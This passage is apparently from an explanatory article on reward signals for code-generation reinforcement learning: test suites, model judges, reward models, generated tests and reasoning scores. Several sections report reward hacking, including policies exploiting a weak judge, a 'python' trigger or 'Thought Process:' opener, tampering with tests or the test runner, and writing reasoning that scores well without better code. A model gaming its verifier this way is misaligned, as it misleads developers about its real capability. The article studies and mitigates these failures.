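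GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain this. Program 3 in the largest-number example gets the same advantage as the correct programs, so training makes it more common relative to the failing programs but not relative to the correct ones. Wrong programs get all of the positive advantage only when no correct program in their group passes, which happened in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed.

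In Rad and colleagues' equations, the most common correct approach to a task tends to crowd out the others. A wrong approach that always passes the verifier would earn the same rewards as a correct one, so it could still crowd out the others on tasks where it started out as the most common.

The researcher also trained two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps with three seeds for each set of tests. None of the 12 runs showed a clear rise in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model, because the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

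The researcher found one sign of harm, but only after seeing the data. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were leaky, training with the extra tests came out 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. However, five tasks accounted for 60% of the combined gap, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern.

These results all come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. A larger model might find more of the gaps in the tests, and a test suite can miss more in a longer program. Weak tests did seem to make training less effective in He and colleagues' comparison, where a 4B model trained on competition problems did worse with TACO's tests than with HardTests.

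### Two runs with model judges

The closest comparison for learned verifiers comes from Plesner and colleagues, who also used MBPP. In two of their runs, a language model replaced the program that executes the tests. It read the policy's code and the tests, then predicted whether each test would pass. Both judges were prompted general-purpose models, not specially trained as verifiers. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on the 90 validation problems, measured by running the tests. The score is roughly the average fraction of tests passed, and it was 0.487 before training.

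| Source of the training reward | Runs | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30B judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4B judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The 30B judge nearly matched the real tests. The final gap of 0.015 is about the same as the variation between seeds. With the 4B judge, the score peaked early, at step 39, and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The peak was also lower than the 0.817 that the same policy reached with the verdicts reversed on a random 40% of groups.

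Plesner and colleagues say that the 4B run is consistent with the policy exploiting its judge, but they don't claim to have shown it. They had only one run per judge, and measured the judge's rewards on the training problems but the true scores on the validation problems. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, and the smaller one accepted more wrong programs relative to correct ones. That comparison is also uncertain, because the judges scored programs from different policies.

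These runs provide less evidence about trained reward models such as CodeScaler. A judge that can see the tests has to predict what the code will do, while a reward model has to decide whether the code is correct without seeing any tests.

### Over-optimization

Researchers had seen this pattern, called *over-optimization*, in reward models well before they used them for code. As training continues, the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for models that follow general written instructions.

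"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The large model labeled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. Policies were then trained on the smaller models' scores, and the large model scored the policies' answers. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

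They found that a simple formula fits the true score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is how far the policy has moved from where it started, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). $\alpha$ reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. In this formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to its original value at about 2.7 times that distance.

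Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and quality has twice the variance of the noise. Then each extra point of score brings, on average, two-thirds of a point of real improvement, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. A policy trained on its scores will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Something similar may have happened in the CodeScaler comparison, where training with the Skywork reward model collapsed and the answers became extremely long.

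Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy can safely move given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

### One task or every task

A gap in a test suite usually rewards a particular wrong program on a particular task, while a reward model's bias can reward the same feature on every task. This suggests that a policy will exploit a biased reward model more easily than an incomplete test suite, though no experiment here isolates that difference.

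Suppose, as in the earlier example, that starting from zero is a bug in 20 tasks and three of the test suites miss it. Training pushes the policy away from the bug on 17 tasks, while on the other three a program with the bug earns the same reward as a correct one. The policy uses the same parameters for all 20 tasks, so overall it should learn to avoid the bug. Now suppose a reward model gives extra credit for confident comments on all 20 tasks. Every update then pushes the policy toward writing them.

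Tests also limit the reward a false positive can get. With an all-or-nothing reward, a wrong program that passes gets 1, the same as a correct program. It can score higher than a correct one only if an expected output is wrong or the comparison rule is faulty. A reward model can score a wrong program higher without any such fault in the tests. In the largest-number example, it gave 0.8 to program 6, which is wrong, and 0.2 to program 2, which is correct.

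The blog post *Physics of RL* gives some theoretical support. In its simple mathematical model, a strategy tailored to each task competes during training with a general one that carries over between tasks. Under most of its assumptions, the general strategy is more likely to win when the tasks are more varied. The post is about models that reason explicitly about how to get reward, but the same argument could apply to any trick that works on every task. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually allow a proper test.

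The experiments so far fit the inference. The word "python" triggered the verifier's error on every sum, and its use spread through the policy's outputs. Each gap in MBPP's tests could be exploited on only one task, and the exploits didn't spread. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues in which a model judge tended to accept any answer that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But these studies also differ in their models, tasks and error rates. A direct test would train the same policy on the same coding tasks with two verifiers that initially make the same number of errors. One verifier would have unrelated gaps in each task, and the other would have a single bias across all of them.

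Tests can lose this advantage in two ways. If one language model writes all the suites, they may all miss the same kind of error, and that gap acts like a reward model's bias. A policy can also learn to special-case the tests or interfere with the program that runs them, a trick that carries over from task to task and can earn full reward without solving anything. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes policies whose real performance stalled or collapsed after they learned to tamper with their tests. Apollo Research has found that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to seek reward, even against their developers' intentions.

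### The kind of error matters more than the rate

Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than how often they occur. This explains why Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier "good enough" while other researchers called noisy data destructive. The first result came mostly from random flips, and the second from wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes.

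The error rate still matters. In one set of results in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

For test suites, the obvious remedy is to find and repair the worst ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a way to do this before training that takes little compute. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each task, and the developer counts how many pass the original tests but fail a stronger set. On the 77 training tasks that this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The researcher estimates that repairing 18 suites would remove about half of all the false positives.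 For some of those 18, the stronger tests needed fixing rather than the original ones.

The check needs repeating as training goes on, because 16 programs are too few to expose every gap. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean.

Hiding the tests from the policy also makes it harder for the policy to tailor a program to them. A developer can also keep some tests out of the reward and use them to monitor progress. If the reward rises while the pass rate on those tests doesn't, the policy is probably gaining from errors in the verifier. If the policy can run commands, the developer needs to protect the test program itself. In one evaluation that Gupta and Joshi cite, tightening the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

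For reward models, one remedy is the periodic retraining described earlier, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate its benefit. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. It must eventually fail as more rounds are added, because the rounds become too short for the formula to work.

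Another option is to use an accurate verifier for some of the steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to get past most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Developers can also train a judge to resist the tricks a policy has found. In one experiment in the survey, this training cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

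## What can be done when good tests are scarce?

Good tests are especially scarce for changes to whole software projects. Tests for a competition problem need only inputs and expected outputs, but a project's tests can't run until someone has prepared an environment with the right libraries. The tests are also often unreliable. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the fault being repaired. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentions, and so reject a valid repair. Other test suites cover too little and accept faulty repairs.

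Instead of running tests, SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for how closely the text of its change matches the change the project's developers made. This takes little compute and works for any fault with a recorded repair, but similar text doesn't guarantee similar behavior. Suppose the developer's repair is the line `(left + right) // 2`, and similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both lines. The faulty `(left + right) / 2` scores 0.97. The line `left + (right - left) // 2`, which always gives the same whole number as the developer's, scores only 0.80.

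### Why did two similar verifiers train so differently?

Shum and colleagues trained reward models for this kind of work. Each model reads a rollout, which is the full record of an agent's attempt, including the files the agent read, the commands it ran and its final change. The model then predicts YES (solved) or NO (not solved). The score is the probability of YES divided by the sum of the probabilities of YES and NO.

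Two early versions of the verifier did almost equally well at best-of-N selection, where verifier A raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5. The policy improved smoothly when trained with verifier A, but training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

Best-of-N selection depends only on which rollout gets the highest score. Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the task. One verifier gives them 0.9 and 0.8, and gives the six failures 0.1. Another gives the two successes 0.9 and 0.1, and the failures 0.5. Best-of-N picks a successful rollout with either verifier. In GRPO, however, the second verifier gives the two successes advantages of 2 and −2 and the failures 0, so the policy learns to avoid one of the correct solutions.

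AUROC, the chance that a verifier scores a success above a failure, does reveal this problem. Verifier A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than verifier B's. Each verifier was trained on 20,000 rollouts, but A's came from several policies and task collections and had two successes for every failure, while B's came from one collection and had four failures for every success.

### What does calibration add?

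Verifier A was also three times better calibrated. A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match real success rates, so that about 70% of the rollouts it scores at 0.7 succeed. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sorted rollouts into ten bins by score and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

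where $n_b$ is the number of rollouts in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a verifier gives 0.9 to 100 rollouts and only 60 of them succeed, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration gives the policy inaccurate feedback on how good its actions are. Their mathematical argument uses a simple training method in which the raw score is the reward. GRPO cancels part of the effect. For example, a verifier that gives every success 0.55 and every failure 0.45 is badly calibrated, but it produces the same advantages as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1. Calibration should matter more when the score is added to a test result, because the size of the score then determines how much it counts relative to the test. Verifier B was worse on both AUROC and calibration, so its collapse doesn't show which one caused it.

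### Building SWE-RM and training with it

To train the final model, SWE-RM, the researchers collected more than 400,000 rollouts from three policies, and about 100,000 of the rollouts were usable. They labeled rollouts by running each task's tests. They dropped tasks that no rollout had solved, since these often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This filter removes many tests that are too strict, along with some tasks that are merely hard, but it doesn't remove tests that are too lenient.

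In several experiments, best-of-N results were a poor guide to calibration. When the training mix changed from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures, the best-of-32 result for one policy fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%, but the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349. The amount of training data also affected calibration. A model trained on 500 rollouts had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000.

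The model also had to read very long rollouts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of them, compared with 99.5% at 128,000. SWE-RM can read up to 256,000 tokens.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repair tasks, using SWE-RM to choose among 32 rollouts raised one policy's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger policy's from 67.0% to 74.6%. SWE-RM's AUROC was 0.78 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second, so it scored the failed rollout above the successful one in more than one in five such pairs. The AUROC was computed over rollouts from all 500 tasks together, so part of it may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help GRPO compare rollouts for the same task.

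Shum and colleagues then used SWE-RM to train a 30B policy, with a close relative of GRPO called GSPO. Their combined reward adds the model's score to a number that depends on the outcome:

$$r = \text{score} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a rollout that fails the tests can't get a higher reward than a rollout that passes them. The score mainly separates rollouts with the same test result.

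The policy solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training with tests alone and 54.8% after training with both signals, a difference of 15 tasks. With SWE-RM alone, the policy learned quickly at first but did less well later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
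|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, and combining the two did best on every benchmark. The poorly calibrated model, trained on 5,000 rollouts, did far worse, although its best-of-N results were comparable to SWE-RM's.

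SWE-RM learned from test results, so it can still reward code with faults that many projects' tests miss. The combined reward still penalizes a valid repair when an overly strict test rejects it. Using SWE-RM alone still requires a prepared environment, because the agent has to run commands while it works.

### Can a model write the tests?

Another option is to have a language model write the tests, then run the code on them and base the reward on the results. Writing a test can be much easier than solving the task, because the model has to work out the answer for only one input. But if there is no reference solution, the model has to predict the expected output itself and may get it wrong.

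Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. (This is a different Wang from the developer of VeRPO.) Their method, CURE, has four steps:

1. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests.
2. Every program runs on all the generated tests and on the task's existing, trusted tests.
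3. Each program earns a reward equal to the number of trusted tests it passes.
4. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test earns the number of wrong programs that fail it. Otherwise it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A valid test that catches seven of the ten wrong programs earns 7, and a test that every program passes earns 0. A test with a wrong expected output earns −4 if four wrong programs pass it and 0 if no program does. The 0 is reasonable because a test that every program fails doesn't change the ranking.

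The reward comes from an analysis of when counting passed tests picks out correct programs. Let $u$ be the share of generated tests that are valid, $p$ the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and $q$ the chance that it passes an invalid one. The analysis assumes that correct programs pass every valid test and no invalid ones. On average, each test then gives a correct program a lead over a wrong one of

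$$\mu = u(1-p) - (1-u)q$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the correct program is almost certain to pass more tests than a wrong one once there are enough tests. In one experiment, a tester trained with CURE had a $p$ of 36.5% and a $q$ of 9.1%. At those rates, only about one test in eight needs to be valid for $\mu$ to be positive. Wrong programs tend to give different wrong answers, so the answer an invalid test expects rarely matches any of theirs.

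Invalid tests do more harm when the answer is yes or no. An invalid test then expects the opposite of the right answer, so any program that gets the input wrong passes it. This makes $q = 1-p$, and the lead becomes $(1-p)(2u-1)$, which is positive only if more than half of the tests are valid.

CURE made the generated tests much more accurate. For a 14B model on CodeForces problems, the share of valid tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 7.3% to 12.1%.

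Wang and colleagues then used a 4B model trained with CURE to write the tests for training another policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, this policy had improved about as much as one trained with ground-truth tests. But the 4B model was much better at programming to begin with. It solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, compared with 33.5% for the untrained 14B policy. It had also learned to write tests with the help of ground-truth tests. The experiment shows that a strong model can write useful tests for a weaker one, but not whether a policy could learn from tests it writes itself.

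### Three other rewards for test writers

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reward whole test suites. Their method, UTRL, trains one model to write suites and another to write programs. A reference solution identifies the valid tests, and the suite's reward is a weighted sum of two parts. The first is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. If three of a suite's five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, this part is 4/6, or 0.67. The second part is the share of the suite's tests that are valid. To stop the model from submitting one trivial test, Lee and colleagues set a minimum suite size and divide the number of valid tests by that minimum when the suite is shorter. With a minimum of ten, a suite with a single valid test and no others scores 0.1 on this part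 instead of 1.

The program writer then trains on the valid tests. A Qwen3-4B policy trained this way solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems, nearly as many as the 15.9% it solved when trained on the dataset's own tests. When trained on tests written by GPT-4o, it stayed below 12%. However, a third round of training the two models against each other brought no notable improvement in the tests.

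*ATGEN* (Li, Dai et al., 2025) trains a model to write tests that expose the fault in a program it is shown. The model earns one reward if a test's expected output is correct and another if the faulty program then fails the test. As the test writer improves, another model supplies programs that pass the test writer's latest test but fail the human-written ones.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TCS, a method that trains for these two goals in separate stages. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who trained on LiveCodeBench's public tests.) In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if its expected output is right. Once about 75% of tests do this, the second stage begins, and a test earns 1 only if its expected output is right and a given wrong program fails it. Starting with the second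 stage doesn't work well, because a weak model almost never writes such a test and so nearly every reward is zero.

The next table applies both methods to program 3, which returns 0 for [−4, −2]. It leaves out ATGen's extra reward for correct formatting.

| Test | ATGen | TCS, first stage | TCS, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] should give 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [−4, −2] should give −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
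| [−4, −2] should give −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ATGen always gives some credit for an easy valid test, while TCS eventually stops doing so. Although program 3 fails the last test, neither rewards it, because a correct program would fail it too.

The inputs that expose bugs are often the ones whose outputs are hardest to predict. Li and colleagues showed this by changing the reward. When they rewarded any input that could expose the bug, even if the model predicted the wrong output, 62.6% of inputs could expose it but only 44.7% of predicted outputs were right. When they rewarded only complete, valid tests that exposed the bug, 47.5% of inputs could expose it and 67.7% of predicted outputs were right. In both cases, only about 30% of tests were valid and caught the bug. Training against harder programs helped, but even the best version caught only 21% of the hardest third of bugs.

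If a reference solution is available, the model doesn't need to predict outputs. *Code-A1* describes a training method that keeps tests with wrong predicted outputs and replaces those outputs with the reference solution's. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, this would have raised the share of useful inputs from 30% to about 63%.

ATGen's tests have also been used as training rewards. A 3B policy did better on two benchmarks when trained with them than with tests from two other models, although the comparison didn't include human-written tests. Xu and colleagues more cautiously reward their policy's programs using only the dataset's tests, and use generated tests to choose among finished programs. For the 7B model, with 16 programs per problem, choosing this way raised accuracy on the TACO problems from 24.1% to 35.4%, compared with 31.1% using a general-purpose reward model. Before TCS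 training, choosing with the reward model had given higher accuracy (24.9%) than choosing with generated tests (18.7%).

These methods reduce the need for tests more at deployment than in training. CURE needs trusted tests to train on, and the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL still depends on reference solutions. ATGen and TCS use both. Xu and colleagues trained only on problems that had at least 50 tests and a solution that passed them all, which left 6,318 of 25,433 problems. Test writers trained on such problems may do worse on the poorly tested ones where developers need them most. An error in a reference solution also teaches the test writer to expect the wrong output.

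### Does it help to generate more tests?

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* studies the effect of having a model write up to 100 batches of tests per problem. A program passes a batch only if it gets every case right, and the program that passes the most batches is selected. Selection improved as the number of batches grew, especially on hard problems. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the gain was about 11 points for programs from Llama3-8B and 5 points for those from the stronger Llama3-70B.

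The researchers also trained a smaller test writer, CodeRM-8B, to imitate tests from Llama3.1-70B that a reference solution passed and that caught wrong programs. This table compares single batches of tests with 100 batches combined by voting, on the extended HumanEval problems. The last column is Youden's J.

| Test writer | Batches | Verdicts that are right | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J |
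|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 1 | 69.6% | 11.2% | 38.6% | 0.50 |
| CodeRM-8B | 100 | 80.5% | 16.5% | 22.7% | 0.61 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 1 | 73.7% | 11.1% | 34.5% | 0.54 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 100 | 78.3% | 17.2% | 26.0% | 0.57 |

Combining batches of tests made correct programs much less likely to be rejected, but more wrong programs passed. The larger model wrote better individual batches, but the smaller model's batches worked better when combined, perhaps because they were more varied.

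If the batches' mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 100 batches that are each right 70% of the time would almost never be wrong. The vote is actually right only about 80% of the time, so the batches must share many of their mistakes. One possible cause is that the test writer, which sees a candidate program while writing the tests, copies the program's faults into them.

### Using agreement among programs and tests

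Agreement between programs and tests provides some evidence that they are correct, even when both are unreliable. CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2022, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The idea is that correct programs behave alike and wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

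Suppose a model writes four tests for the largest-number task, two of them with wrong expected outputs. These are the results for the eight programs in the running example:

| Programs | [3, 1, 2] → 3 | [2, 4, 9] → 9 | [5, 8] → 13 (wrong) | [−4, −2] → 0 (wrong) | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 (starts from zero) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
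| 4 and 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 5, 7 and 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

The test that expects 13 doesn't affect the choice, because no program passes it. The test that expects 0 contains the same mistake as program 3, so counting passed tests would select program 3. CodeT selects the correct pair because two programs agree.

But if one more program starts from zero, that group's score becomes 2 × 3 = 6, and CodeT selects the bug. A mistake that the programs and tests share increases both numbers in the product. This is a realistic risk when the same model writes both, or when an unclear task description leads different models to misread it in the same way.

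B4, a method from Mouxiang Chen and colleagues (2024), replaces CodeT's product with a Bayesian calculation. It estimates which combination of correct programs and valid tests best explains the whole table, given assumptions about how often each kind of error occurs. In a simple version, suppose that 25% of programs are correct, 60% of tests are valid, and wrong programs pass 40% of valid tests and 10% of invalid ones. For the table above, the odds are then about 3 to 1 in favor of programs 1 and 2 over program 3. If a second program that starts from zero is added, the odds become about 7 to 1 in favor of the bug. The calculation treats the two programs' matching mistakes as independent, so it counts them as strong evidence that their shared answer is right.

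More elaborate scoring doesn't always beat counting, either. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* compares methods given the same budget and tests written by Llama3.1-70B. On the extended HumanEval problems, choosing at random among Llama3-8B's programs gave 53.6% accuracy, CodeT's more elaborate scoring gave 65.3%, and counting passed batches gave 72.0%. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the figures were 12.0%, 12.6% and 13.3%, so neither kind of selection helped much.

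### Scoring the reasoning as well as the program

If tests exist but are weak, a reward model can add information about how the policy reached its answer. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to score the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. A 32B model wrote reasoning for each problem, then produced improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

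During training, the reasoning score counts only if the program passes every test:

$$R = \text{format} + \text{tests} + \text{tests} \times \text{reasoning score}$$

The format and test terms are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A well-formatted program that fails the tests therefore earns 1, no matter how good its reasoning looks, while one that passes earns between 2 and 3.

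This restriction mattered. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to every program's reward, the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while accuracy on LiveCodeBench stagnated. The policy had learned to write reasoning that scored higher without writing better programs. Weighting the score by the fraction of tests passed also did worse than adding it only when a program passed every test.

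With the restriction in place, training raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 50.4 to 58.5. Training with tests alone raised it to 54.9. The extra score can help when tests are weak. On a problem about perfect squares, for example, the policy trained with tests alone produced reasoning that left out negative numbers and a program that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. That reasoning scored 0.06. The policy trained with ReCode produced reasoning that included negative numbers from the start, and it scored 0.22. An accurate reasoning score could also separate program 3 from the correct programs when the tests can't.

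The reasoning score also produces updates from groups in which every program passes. But in those groups, GRPO gives some correct programs negative advantages, even if the scores barely differ. The reward model is not very accurate at comparing reasoning. On 219 manually checked pairs, it gave the better reasoning a higher score 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

ReCode still gives the extra reward for reasoning only to programs that pass the tests. A wrong program that passes can earn almost as much as a correct one if its reasoning is persuasive, and a correct program that fails a faulty test gets no credit for its reasoning.
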